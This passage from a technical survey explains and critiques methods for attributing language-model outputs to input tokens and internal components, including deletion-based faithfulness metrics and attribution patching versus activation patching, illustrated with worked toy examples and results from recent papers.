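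$$\text{TPS} = p(\text{sense} \mid \text{context, question}) - p(\text{sense} \mid \text{question})$$

For "run", the model assigned 93% probability to fast movement on foot before any context. A sentence about running along a forest trail can therefore score at most 0.07, however clear it is. A sentence about a run scored in the fifth inning can score close to 1, because the baseball sense starts with a low probability. The difference comes from these starting probabilities and doesn't mean that the model understands the baseball sentence better.

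Nguyen and colleagues generated 100 sentences for each of the four senses of "run". They also tested 100 words with four senses each. The context significantly raised the probability of the intended sense for 92.25% of the 400 senses, and it significantly lowered the probability of the other senses in every case. A second version of the score gives less weight to shifts between senses with similar definitions.

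This is causal evidence about whole contexts, since the researchers compared the model's answers with and without them. Using many sentences for the same sense also provides the variation in wording that the crossed design requires. But the model was answering a question about definitions. It could choose the baseball definition because the context contains "inning", yet not use that sense of "run" when it continues a text. The score also applies to the whole context, so it doesn't show which word was responsible.

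Defaults also matter in translation when the source text leaves a person's gender open. English "reader" can refer to a man or a woman, but German usually requires a choice between "Leser" and "Leserin". In *What Triggers my Model?*, Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems (2025) gave the translation model OPUS-MT 60 English sentences with this ambiguity, and it chose the masculine form in 88.3% of them. They then wrote a version of each translation with the opposite gender and computed contrastive saliency scores for the first word that differed, such as "der" rather than "die".

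Hackenbuchner and colleagues then compared the highest-scoring English words with those that human annotators had marked as influencing their impression of the person's gender. In a sentence about a scotch maker who wanted to engage with a "consumer", the top two words were "scotch", with 7.9% of the total saliency, and "maker", with 7.5%. Across all sentences, the best match was 83%, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model and people respond to much the same context.

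The end-of-sentence tokens were among the most salient, but the researchers removed them before the comparison, along with punctuation, articles, some other determiners and the word for the person. The 83% therefore applies only to the remaining words.

The match rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because a word counted as a match if any of the twenty people who annotated the sentence had marked it. When the researchers included enough top words to cover half of the remaining saliency, 75% still matched, so the annotators had probably marked a large share of the words. When at least two annotators had to mark a word, the best match rate fell to 68%. The paper doesn't report a match rate for randomly chosen words, which would have been a useful comparison.

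A match with human judgements makes the scores plausible but doesn't show that the words caused the translation. Hackenbuchner and colleagues say they don't claim to give a faithful explanation. To test whether "scotch" led the model to choose the masculine German form of "consumer", they could replace "scotch" with "perfume" and measure how the probabilities of the masculine and feminine forms change. Replacing it with "whisky" would then change the word but keep any stereotype about the product. Measuring probabilities matters because the model chooses the masculine form so often that the translation may stay the same even when "scotch" has an effect.

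## Testing token scores by deleting and replacing words

Replacing "scotch" with "perfume" would test the score of one word. To test a whole scoring method, researchers automatically change hundreds or thousands of texts. They usually delete words, because then nobody has to choose replacements. If a method correctly identifies what the model relied on, deleting the words it scores highest should change the output more than deleting other words.

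### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard measures come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. Let $p(x)$ be the probability the model gives to its original prediction for the text $x$, and let $R$ be the set of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. Then

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output's probability when the highest-scoring tokens are removed, so it should be large. Sufficiency is the fall when only those tokens are kept, so it should be small. In an invented example, suppose the model gives "fished" a probability of 0.60 after "The angler walked to the bank and", and we take the two highest-scoring tokens from each of two methods.

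| Top two tokens | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "angler", "bank" | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| "to", "and" | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The two methods have almost the same comprehensiveness. Deleting "and" makes "fished" unlikely, but it also makes "deposited" unlikely. The methods differ clearly in sufficiency, because "to and" does not suggest fishing.

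Both measures depend on $k$, so researchers often average over several values. Both also test the top tokens only as a group. If deleting ten tokens has a large effect, one of them may be responsible for all of it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) therefore adds a second measure, the linear datamodeling score. The paper removes many random sets of tokens and, for each set, adds up the scores of the tokens that remain. The measure is the rank correlation between these sums and the model's actual probabilities, which equals 1 if both put the shortened texts in the same order.

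### Text with holes

The main objection to these tests is that models are not trained on text with missing words. A model's response to "The walked to the bank and" may reflect how it handles damaged text more than how it used "angler". The objection is especially strong for sufficiency tests, because a film review reduced to a tenth of its words barely resembles ordinary text. Deleting some words also damages a sentence more than deleting others, so a method that gives high scores to words that hold a sentence together could do well on comprehensiveness even if those words contain no information about the answer.

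One reply is to retrain the model. Hooker and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They removed the highest-scoring pixels from the training and test images, trained a new classifier, and measured how much accuracy it lost. Many popular methods did no better than a random choice of pixels. The new classifier has been trained on images with missing pixels, but it is a different classifier from the original. If we delete "angler" from every training text, a new model may learn to rely on "rod" and lose no accuracy, although the original model relied on "angler". Retraining a large language model for each scoring method would also be very expensive.

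Another reply is to fill the hole with a natural word. Zhao and Shan (2024) do this in *ReAGent*, a scoring method that uses a second language model, RoBERTa, to propose replacements. This keeps the text fluent, but the result depends on which word the second model happens to choose. To avoid relying on one choice, a researcher can average over all the alternatives, which statisticians call marginalising:

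$$\text{Effect}_i = S(x) - \sum_w q(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, S(x_{i \to w})$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the second model gives to the word $w$ in the gap, and $x_{i \to w}$ is the text with $w$ in place of token $i$. Suppose the second model proposes "man" with a probability of 0.7, "fisherman" with 0.2 and "lender" with 0.1. Suppose also that $S$, the logit of "fished" minus that of "deposited", is −1, 3.2 and −4 for these words. The average, weighted by probability, is −0.46. Since $S$ is 3 for the original sentence, "angler" has an effect of 3.46. If the sentence also mentions a rod, the second model will mostly propose "fisherman", and the effect of "angler" will shrink towards zero. Like any replacement effect, it depends on the alternatives used to calculate it.

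A more radical reply is to train the model on incomplete text from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets two conditions for a faithful score. The first, agreement, requires that the scores predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out:

$$|\Delta \ell - \widehat{\Delta \ell}\,| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta \ell$ is the observed change in the output's logit, $\widehat{\Delta \ell}$ is the change that the scores imply, and $\xi$ is the permitted error. The second condition, validity, requires that training included inputs changed in the same way. According to the paper, gradient scores fail the first condition because they describe tiny changes, and tests with zero vectors or random tokens fail the second.

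The paper comes from Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B and so has an interest in the conclusion that explanations of ordinary models are unreliable. The two conditions are still useful because they separate a wrong prediction about an intervention from an intervention that makes little sense for the model.

Masking is a valid test for Steerling-8B because its training included masked tokens throughout. Each input score is the change in the logit when one token is masked, so a test that applies the same mask will always agree with the score. Masking two tokens together may give a different result from the sum of their scores, because the sum can miss the joint effect of redundant cues such as "angler" and "rod".

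The paper adds that developers can train a finished model further on masked text, though with weaker guarantees. As with retraining, the scores then describe the model after that training.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can test saliency scores without deleting words if they already know which token the model relies on. In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"*, Bastings and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in the training data of text classifiers. In the simplest version, they inserted an artificial token into some texts so that its presence determined the label. They then confirmed that the trained model followed the token and checked whether a saliency method ranked it first. Some of the most popular versions of the methods did poorly even on the simplest shortcuts. The results also differed between BERT and an older LSTM network, so Bastings and colleagues recommended repeating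 the test for each new combination of task and model.

Because the researchers confirm by intervention that the model relies on the planted token, a low score for that token is clearly a mistake. A high score is weaker evidence that the method works, because in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, attribution methods highlighted the watermark about equally whether or not the classifier depended on it. A planted-shortcut test should therefore include a second model, trained on texts in which the token is unrelated to the label. A strange token that determines the label by itself is also easier to detect than a cue such as "angler", whose effect depends on the rest of the sentence.

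Grammatical agreement provides natural test cases, such as the nouns in Ding and Koehn's tests, so nothing has to be planted in the text. But English grammar determines which noun should score high, and the model may have used another clue, so Ding and Koehn counted this as a test of plausibility and tested faithfulness separately. Both studies predate today's chat models, and neither shows how well a method works on a long prompt with a chat template.

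### Metrics that depend on how many words remain

Deletion tests usually treat the top $k$ tokens alike and ignore the differences between their scores. "Soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the scores themselves. After scaling them to lie between 0 and 1, a program keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and otherwise sets it to zero. Soft sufficiency, known as Soft-NS, is

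$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D)}{D_0}$$

where $D$ is the distance between the model's original next-token probabilities and those for the thinned text, and $D_0$ is the same distance when every embedding is zero. A value near 1 means that the surviving tokens were enough to preserve the prediction. The soft version of comprehensiveness, Soft-NC, removes each token with a probability equal to its score and divides the resulting distance by $D_0$. Higher values are better for both.

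*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) points out a flaw in this procedure. The expected number of surviving tokens is the sum of the scores, so a method with generally high scores keeps more of the text. Suppose one method scores four tokens 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another scores each of them 0.5. The first keeps 1.2 tokens on average and the second keeps 2, even though the second doesn't distinguish between the tokens.

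Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a fixed value $\pi$. For an average of 0.5, $\alpha$ is about 0.46, and the first method's scores become about 0.95, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.35. The order stays the same, and both methods now keep two tokens on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the resulting curve.

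Huang and Chan tested the original metric with Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews from IMDb, and the corrected one with Llama and Mistral-7B. The table ranks the eight methods that appear in both comparisons by sufficiency. Grad-ELLM is their own method, which combines gradients with attention. DeepLIFT compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, and value zeroing measures the effect of setting token representations inside the network to zero.

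| Method | Words kept on average, original metric | Rank, original metric | Ranks in the two models with equal retention (better rank first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 1 | 3, 5 |
| Random scores | 80 | 2 | 8, 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 3 | 4, 7 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 4 (tied) | 4, 5 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 4 (tied) | 6, 7 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 6 | 3, 6 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 17 | 7 | 1, 2 |
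| Value zeroing | 8 | 8 | 1, 2 |

On the original metric, random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM by keeping the most words. When all methods kept equally many words, random scores came last in both models, and the two methods previously ranked lowest moved to the top. Rankings by uncorrected Soft-NS may therefore mostly reflect how large each method's scores are.

The results for the corrected version of comprehensiveness are less reassuring. On SST2, a set of short film-review sentences, random scores had the highest value of all nine methods in one model and the second-highest in the other. On average over five datasets, random scores also beat some established methods in each model. Huang and Chan observe that methods tend to beat random scores only when $\pi$ is above about 0.5. They leave open whether the models need more context or the methods put the top tokens in the wrong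 order.

Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness in both models, but in one of them this depended on a single dataset, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions. Its value there was 2.40, while most values on the other datasets were below 0.8. (Values above 1 are possible because removing some tokens can change the prediction more than zeroing all of them.) Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average in that model drops to fourth, behind value zeroing, attention weights and DeepLIFT. Huang and Chan acknowledge that a text with zeroed embeddings still differs from natural text, so the correction makes the comparison fairer but doesn't resolve the main objection.

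### Recent methods described as causal

Several recent papers describe their scores as causal or causally faithful. The methods differ in how much intervention goes into computing the score. *Jacobian Scopes* uses none. Let $y$ be the last hidden state, from which the model predicts the next token, and let $J_t$ be the matrix of derivatives of $y$ with respect to the embedding of token $t$. The score is

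$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2$$

where $v$ is a direction chosen by the user. If $v$ is the output vector of "fished", the score is the ordinary gradient norm for the logit of "fished". The paper calls this Semantic Scope. For Fisher Scope, $v$ is the direction in which a small shift of $y$ changes the whole set of next-token probabilities most. For Temperature Scope, $v$ is the direction of $y$ itself, which makes the score a measure of influence on the model's confidence.

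The paper then tests the scores by replacing the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and recording the fall in the log-probability of the correct next word. The tests cover six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets: story passages whose last word depends on distant context, and German sentences with English translations. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on the stories, the average fall was 0.26 when the tokens were chosen at random, 1.28 when they were chosen by gradient × input and 1.32 when they were chosen by Fisher Scope. These falls correspond to reducing the correct word's probability to about 77%, 28% and 27% of its original value.

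The best of the three Scopes significantly outperformed the best older method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. In one combination, on Gemma-3 4B, it did significantly worse than integrated gradients. The advantages were mostly small compared with the gap between all the gradient methods and random choice, as in the example. The comparison also slightly favours the new methods, because it sets the best of three Scopes against the best of two older methods, and both were selected on the same passages used for the significance test.

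The paper repeated the test with padding tokens instead of zero vectors, and a Scope now had the best or joint-best average in all 12 combinations. But for Gemma-3 1B, padding almost eliminated the differences between the five gradient methods. On the stories, zero vectors had produced falls of 0.69 for integrated gradients and 1.67 for Fisher Scope. With padding, all five methods had falls of 0.80 or 0.81, compared with 0.63 for random tokens. Most of Fisher Scope's lead in this model therefore depended on using zero vectors.

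The paper argues that success in this test makes local sensitivity "a reliable proxy for genuine causal relevance". The results show that large gradients help locate groups of tokens whose removal matters, but they don't establish that any single token's score is right or show what would happen if another word replaced that token. Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope never use the correct next word, yet they did as well as the methods that do. So a score can pass this test without explaining why the model preferred the correct word to another. The paper is more cautious in its limitations section, where it describes the scores as local, first-order relationships.

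Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, include a deletion effect in the score itself:

$$\text{HETA}_i = M_i\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\, C_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\, I_i\right)$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the attention that reaches the final position through all the layers, adjusted for the size of the vectors the token passes on. $C_i$ is the curvature of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding, and $I_i$ measures how much the next-token probabilities change when the token is masked. Only $I_i$ comes from an intervention on the text, and a small $M_i$ can make even a large masking effect count for almost nothing in the score.

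The curvature term is meant to detect words whose gradient has vanished. It works in the toy model with one cue and one function token, $L = 2\tanh(3s)\,m$. At $s = m = 1$, the curvature is 0.35 for the cue and zero for the function token, which reverses the order of their gradient scores. But when saturation is stronger, the curvature nearly vanishes too. At $s = 2$, the cue's gradient is about 0.00015 and its curvature about 0.0009. The same problem affects Pramanik and colleagues' own example, the function $\log(1 + e^z)$ at very negative $z$, where a large change in $z$ matters although the gradient is almost zero. At $z = -10$, the slope and the curvature are both about 0.000045.

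Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA with Soft-NC and Soft-NS, the metrics that depend on how many words a method keeps. For GPT-J 6B on a dataset of long-distance word relations, HETA had a Soft-NC of 10.3, compared with 2.05 for the next-best method. The results don't include the number of words each method kept, so part of this lead could come from larger token scores. The Soft-NS values range from −0.22 to 2.60, so they must be on a different scale from the one defined above, which only runs from 0 to 1.

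A second test combined a passage from a story with a passage containing the answer to a science question. The metric is the share of the total score that falls on the relevant words in the science passage, minus the share that falls on the story. HETA's scores are never negative and are supposed to add up to one, so the result can't exceed 1. But the paper reports values between 4.25 and 5.10, so the metric must have been computed differently from the description. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking labelled the relevant words, although the abstract refers to "human annotations". These results don't establish HETA's claim to causal faithfulness, even though one component of its scores does measure the effect of deletion.

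Cohen-Wang and colleagues go further and learn their scores from deletions. They define a token's influence as its deletion effect on the probability of the generated text. Their method, AT2, predicts this effect from attention weights:

$$\text{AT2}_i = \sum_{h} \theta_h\, a_h(i)$$

Here $a_h(i)$ is the average attention from head $h$ to token $i$ while the model generates the answer, and $\theta_h$ is a learned weight. To learn the weights, the researchers take 2,000 examples and mask each one 32 times, hiding a new random half of its tokens each time. They then adjust $\theta$ until the summed scores of the visible tokens correlate as strongly as possible with the logit-transformed probability of the answer. This takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes, but the weights can be reused. Scoring a new text takes less than half the time of a forward pass.

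Hiding random halves can reveal redundant cues that deleting one token at a time misses. In the toy model with two redundant cues, if the function token stays in place, deleting "angler" changes $L$ by only 0.01 when "rod" remains but by 1.99 when "rod" is hidden. Hiding each cue half the time therefore gives "angler" an average effect of about 1.00. Scores trained on such data can reflect that either cue would have been enough.

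The tests used 400 new examples from each of several datasets, with Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. AT2 consistently did better than gradient norms and averaged attention weights, both on the effect of removing the five highest-scoring parts of the text and on the linear datamodeling score. It performed about as well as fitting a separate model to many deletions for each example. AT2 did almost as well when its training examples came from a general dataset instead of the task being tested. Averaged attention scored low, especially for Phi-3.5-mini, which suggests that part of the problem with attention maps is treating all heads alike.

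Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested AT2 by measuring answer accuracy, rather than how well its scores predicted the effects of deletions. Each question in HotpotQA comes with several passages, only two of which are needed. The models answered more accurately when given only the passages that AT2 scored highest than when given the full text.

Of these methods, AT2 has the test that best matches its claim, because it predicts the effect of hiding text and the researchers test it by hiding text. The results therefore don't extend to replacing "angler" with "lender". AT2 is trained to maximise a correlation, so its scores have no natural unit. A score of 0.4 doesn't mean that hiding the token lowers a probability or logit by 0.4.

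### A low score for "commas"

These tests mostly concern high scores, but people who investigate a model's mistakes also draw conclusions from low ones. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* examines failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks, which cover following instructions, mathematics, programming and tasks for AI agents. For each failure, several language models and then human annotators identified the first wrong token. The researchers looked for an alternative token that would have led the model to a correct response. They then computed contrastive scores for the pair using AttnLRP, a modified form of gradient × input with special rules for passing scores back through the layers.

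On three of the four benchmarks, the input scores alone revealed the source of most of the failures analysed. In mathematics, a substantial share remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the hidden states. The analysis covered only failures with a suitable pair of tokens, which made up between 17% and 41% of all failures, depending on the benchmark. The figure for the agent tasks was 17%, so "most" could mean as little as 9% of all failures there. The researchers themselves judged whether each map revealed the source, by examining it and comparing their judgements.

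The most common diagnosis was that the model had given too little weight to a relevant token. In one example, a user asks for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and forbids commas. Qwen3-0.6B begins "In the land of thy golden halls" and adds a comma, where " and" would have complied. A negative score means that a token favours " and" over the comma, so we would expect "commas" in the instruction to have a negative score. It has a clear negative score in Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B, and the paper interprets this difference as the smaller model underweighting the instruction.

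The evidence for this interpretation is the comparison with the larger model, and the paper's account of the case doesn't include an intervention on "commas". The interpretation may well be right, since the smaller model did break the rule. But "commas" could have a low score for other reasons, such as saturation or routes whose effects cancel. The instruction could also have influenced the model but been outweighed by the style of the text, which favoured a comma.

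The paper also reports a more general intervention, in which masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to turn a model away from its wrong choice. This supports the high scores of tokens that promote an error, but it can't confirm that a token with a low score had too little influence.

One could test the diagnosis by replacing "commas" with "colons" in the instruction and measuring the logit of the comma minus that of " and" in both models. If the difference hardly changes in Qwen3-0.6B but rises sharply in Qwen3-4B, the smaller model did underweight the word. If it rises sharply in both, the smaller model was already using the instruction, and the low score was misleading. The test takes only two forward passes per model, one for each version of the prompt.

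## Gradient estimates of interventions inside the network

Replacing a word in a prompt, such as "commas" with "colons", can show whether the word affects a model's output, but not where in the network the model uses the word's information. To find out where, researchers use activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Each location they test requires another run, so they often estimate the results from gradients instead. These estimates resemble saliency scores, but each one predicts the result of a specific intervention, so researchers can check it by performing that intervention.

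### What activation patching measures

In the crossed design for word sense, the researcher ran the "lender" sentence, stored the hidden state at "bank" after a middle layer, and used it to replace the hidden state at the same place in the "angler" run. The remaining layers then computed as usual. In the invented numbers, $S$ (the logit of "fished" minus the logit of "deposited") fell from 3 to −1, while the "lender" sentence on its own gave −4.

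Dividing the change by the difference between the two sentences gives the share of that difference that the copied state transfers:

$$\text{Share} = \frac{S_{\text{patched}} - S_{\text{angler}}}{S_{\text{lender}} - S_{\text{angler}}} = \frac{-1-3}{-4-3} \approx 0.57$$

The shares for different places needn't add up to 1. In an earlier example, copying the hidden state at "angler" lowered $S$ from 3 to −2, a share of 0.71. Information that passes through "angler" can later pass through "bank", and it then counts toward both shares.

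Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, used the same formula to study how Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B distinguish a consequence from a contrast. The models had to choose "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was able to pass the exam" and in versions with "yet" in place of "so". Both versions have the same number of words, so their positions line up. In Llama, patching at "so" or "yet" changed the answer only in early to middle layers. At the last token, copying the whole hidden state began to flip the answer around layer 15 of 32, so the information that determines the answer had apparently reached that position by then.

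A large effect shows that, in this sentence, the difference between the two hidden states is enough to change the output. It doesn't show what that difference represents, which is why the patching results on homonyms were hard to interpret. The effect also depends on the contrast sentence, just as a replacement effect depends on the replacement. If the contrast sentence were "The fisherman walked to the bank and", where $S$ is 3.2, copying the state at "bank" would probably change almost nothing.

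Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models, that the contrasting input largely defines the task. In their example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the right continuation is "Mary". If the contrasting input replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model prefers "Mary" to a random name, rather than how it produces "Mary".

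A small effect is harder to interpret because other parts of the network may compensate. Suppose component A adds 3 to $S$, and a later component B adds whatever is missing, so $B = 3 - A$. Normally B adds nothing and $S$ is 3. If we set A to zero, B rises to 3 and $S$ is still 3. The measured effect of patching A is zero, even though A supplied all of $S$ in the original run. Researchers call this self-repair. Two components that hold the same information can similarly hide each other's effects, like "angler" and "rod" in a deletion test.

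### Deriving attribution patching

Let $h$ be the hidden state at one place in the "angler" run and $h'$ the state at the same place in the "lender" run. Activation patching measures $S(h') - S(h)$, with everything before that place unchanged. If $h'$ is close to $h$, the gradient gives an approximation:

$$S(h') - S(h) \approx (h' - h)\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial h}$$

The right-hand side is the attribution patching score. Computing it for every place in the network takes only one forward pass for each sentence and one backward pass. The same formula works for a single component, such as an attention head or a neuron in an MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position separately). Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, so patching them one by one would take 458,752 forward passes.

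Gradient × input on hidden states, the score in the diabetes study, is $h \cdot \partial S/\partial h$. This is the attribution patching estimate for replacing $h$ with zeros, with the sign reversed. Multiplying the gradient by $h' - h$ instead estimates the effect of replacing $h$ with a specific alternative, $h'$, so only positions where the two differ can have nonzero scores. In a left-to-right model, every position before "angler" has the same hidden state in both runs, so its score is exactly zero. That includes the marker at the beginning of the text, which received much of the saliency in Nguyen's study of OLMoE. Positions after "angler", including "and", can still have nonzero scores because their hidden states may contain information about the angler or the lender.

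Even when the alternative is specified, the gradient is not a reliable guide to the effect of a large change. In the toy model $L = 2\tanh(3s)\,m$, we can treat $s$ as the hidden state at the cue and keep $m$ at 1. Copying the "lender" state into the "angler" run then lowers $L$ by 3.98, but the estimated fall is only 0.12 because of saturation, the same error as before. The estimate also depends on which run supplies the gradient. The true difference in $L$ between "hiker" ($s = 0.3$) and "angler" ($s = 1$) is 0.56, but the estimate is 0.04 with the gradient from the "angler" run and 2.05 with the gradient from the "hiker" run.

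### Finding circuits

Some of the best evidence for attribution patching comes from the part of MIB that tests how well methods find circuits. A circuit is a set of components and connections that is supposed to account for how the model performs a task. A method first scores the connections. The benchmark then keeps only the highest-scoring ones, sets everything else to the values from the contrasting input, and computes

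$$f = \frac{S_{\text{circuit}} - S_{\text{empty}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{empty}}}$$

where $S_{\text{empty}}$ is the output when every component has its value from the contrasting input. In the running example, $S_{\text{full}}$ is 3 and $S_{\text{empty}}$ is −4. If the top 5% of connections give an $S$ of 2, then $f$ is 6/7, or about 0.86. Mueller and colleagues repeat this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. They then measure the area under the resulting curve and the area between the curve and 1.

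Attribution methods and mask optimisation, which learns which connections to keep, did best on this benchmark task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies the benchmark's two best attribution methods as attribution patching on connections, with replacement activations taken from a contrasting input, and a variant that averages gradients as integrated gradients does.

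This tests whole sets of connections. A method can do well if it ranks the important connections near the top, even if it misjudges the size of every effect.

### The size of the errors

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how far individual estimates are from the true effects. They write the error as

$$\underbrace{S(h+\delta) - S(h)}_{\text{true effect}} - \underbrace{\delta \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial h}}_{\text{estimate}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

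with $\delta = h' - h$. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $S$ with respect to $h$, and describes how the slope itself changes. Their diagnosis is that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times the component's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature left errors of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction.

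Their second-order correction therefore adds the term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$ for the whole network. They compute this term for a component with one additional backward pass, without constructing the full matrix $H$. For large changes, they divide the path from $h$ to $h'$ into several steps and apply the correction at each step. The toy model shows why the number of steps matters.

| Change in $L$ | "Lender" state copied into the "angler" run | "Angler" state copied into the "hiker" run |
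|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.12 | 2.05 |
| One second-order step | −0.83 | −1.03 |
| Five second-order steps | −3.96 | 0.51 |
| Activation patching | −3.98 | 0.56 |

A single step helps a little in the first case. In the second it overshoots and gives the wrong sign.

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on 14 combinations of model and task. The tasks were choosing the right name, as in the sentence about Mary and John; completing a range of years so that the second year is later than the first; and completing factual statements. They averaged the errors for the five components with the largest true effects, then divided by the range of true effects. The table shows the resulting errors, in per cent, for seven of the combinations.

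| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too costly |
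| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

Across all 14 combinations, the error of plain attribution patching ranged from 7.4% to 68.7%. The paper's text says a single correction step reduces errors on attention heads by 72–90%, but in its table only one combination improved by more than 62%. For Pythia-410M on names, the correction step more than doubled the error, as in the second column of the toy example.

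The results on factual statements don't fit the diagnosis well. By the same argument as completeness, averaging the gradient along the whole path from $h$ to $h'$ should give the exact effect if there are enough steps. For both Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-410M, five second-order steps and ten steps of integrated gradients gave almost the same error, and both estimates were far from the measured effect. Some of the error therefore probably has another source, such as a difference between the intervention these methods estimate and the one the researchers carried out.

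Gradient estimates can rank components usefully even when they get the sizes of the effects badly wrong. For GPT-2 on names, attribution patching put 19 of the 20 most important attention heads in its top 20. It ranked the remaining head, the seventh most important, 27th because its estimate was 4.4 times too small. The correction moved that head up to 12th. GIM, a gradient method aimed at benchmarks like MIB, estimated individual effects less accurately than attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. Success at finding circuits therefore doesn't guarantee accurate estimates for single components.

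To flag estimates that may be inaccurate, Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

### An estimate with the wrong sign

Attribution patching can work well in one model and fail in another of the same kind. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions in five ways, such as using a synonym, swapping "left" and "right", or deleting the text. They used attribution patching to estimate the effect of restoring each layer's original activation, and checked some layers by activation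 patching. They measured the model's prediction error against a demonstrated movement.

The estimates correlated with the measured effects at 0.946 in the model GR00T N1.7 and at 0.089 in π0.5. When the researchers reversed directions in the instructions for π0.5, the estimates for four layers had the wrong sign and were much too small. They ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0013, while the measured effects ranged from about −0.05 to −0.35. By the paper's formula, a negative effect means that restoring the original activation brings the movement closer to the demonstrated one, as we would expect.

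Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that a threshold or saturation could explain the reversed sign. Leaving out the directional changes raised the correlation in π0.5 only to 0.097, so these changes weren't the only cause of the low correlation. Wulff and Cangelosi also suggest that self-repair could explain the negative estimates in the last layers of both models. But if the published formula is correct, ordinary reliance on the instruction would produce negative values anyway, and the positive values are harder to explain.

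### Contributions to a reward

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared patching with a score that involves no gradient. The subject was reward models, which rate an answer with a single number and help developers train chat models. A reward model computes this number from the last hidden state, which is the sum of the embedding and everything that the attention and MLP components have added:

$$r = w \cdot h_{\text{final}} + b = \sum_j w \cdot c_j + b$$

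Here $c_j$ is what component $j$ adds, and $w \cdot c_j$ is its score. The score is a projection onto the output that measures how far the component's contribution points in the direction that raises the reward. It leaves out the component's effects through later components. In the self-repair example, A would have a score of 3. Attribution patching would include B's response and correctly estimate an effect of zero, because A's two routes to the output have slopes of 1 and −1. If B reacted only once A fell below a threshold, the gradient would miss that response too.

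On one pair of answers that differed in helpfulness, the last MLP in the Skywork reward model had the highest score, 5.60, but almost no patching effect. The first MLP had the largest patching effect, 30.31, and an unremarkable score. Across six comparisons, the rank correlation between the sizes of the scores and the patching effects ranged from −0.445 to 0.125.

The evidence is more limited than the abstract suggests. The abstract mentions about 695 pairs of answers per model, but the comparison with patching used only one pair for each of three qualities (helpfulness, correctness and safety) in each of two models, with 64 components per pair. Nadaf acknowledges this and treats the individual correlations as point estimates.

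Nadaf attributes the result to parallel paths that compensate for a missing late MLP. That can't fully explain the result for the last MLP, because only a normalisation step and the final projection come after it. If 5.60 is the last MLP's contribution to the better answer alone, a simpler explanation is that it contributes nearly as much to the worse answer, so exchanging the two contributions changes little.

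The large effects in early layers are also hard to interpret. In this model, the rewards for the two answers in a helpfulness pair differed by 6.4 on average, much less than the change of 30.31 from patching the first MLP. Unlike the "angler" and "lender" sentences, the two answers consist of different words and often differ in length, so copying early activations from one to the other may have produced a mixture that doesn't resemble any real text. The study shows that direct contributions and patching effects can differ, but it didn't test gradient estimates.

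### Scores for a probe and effects on the model

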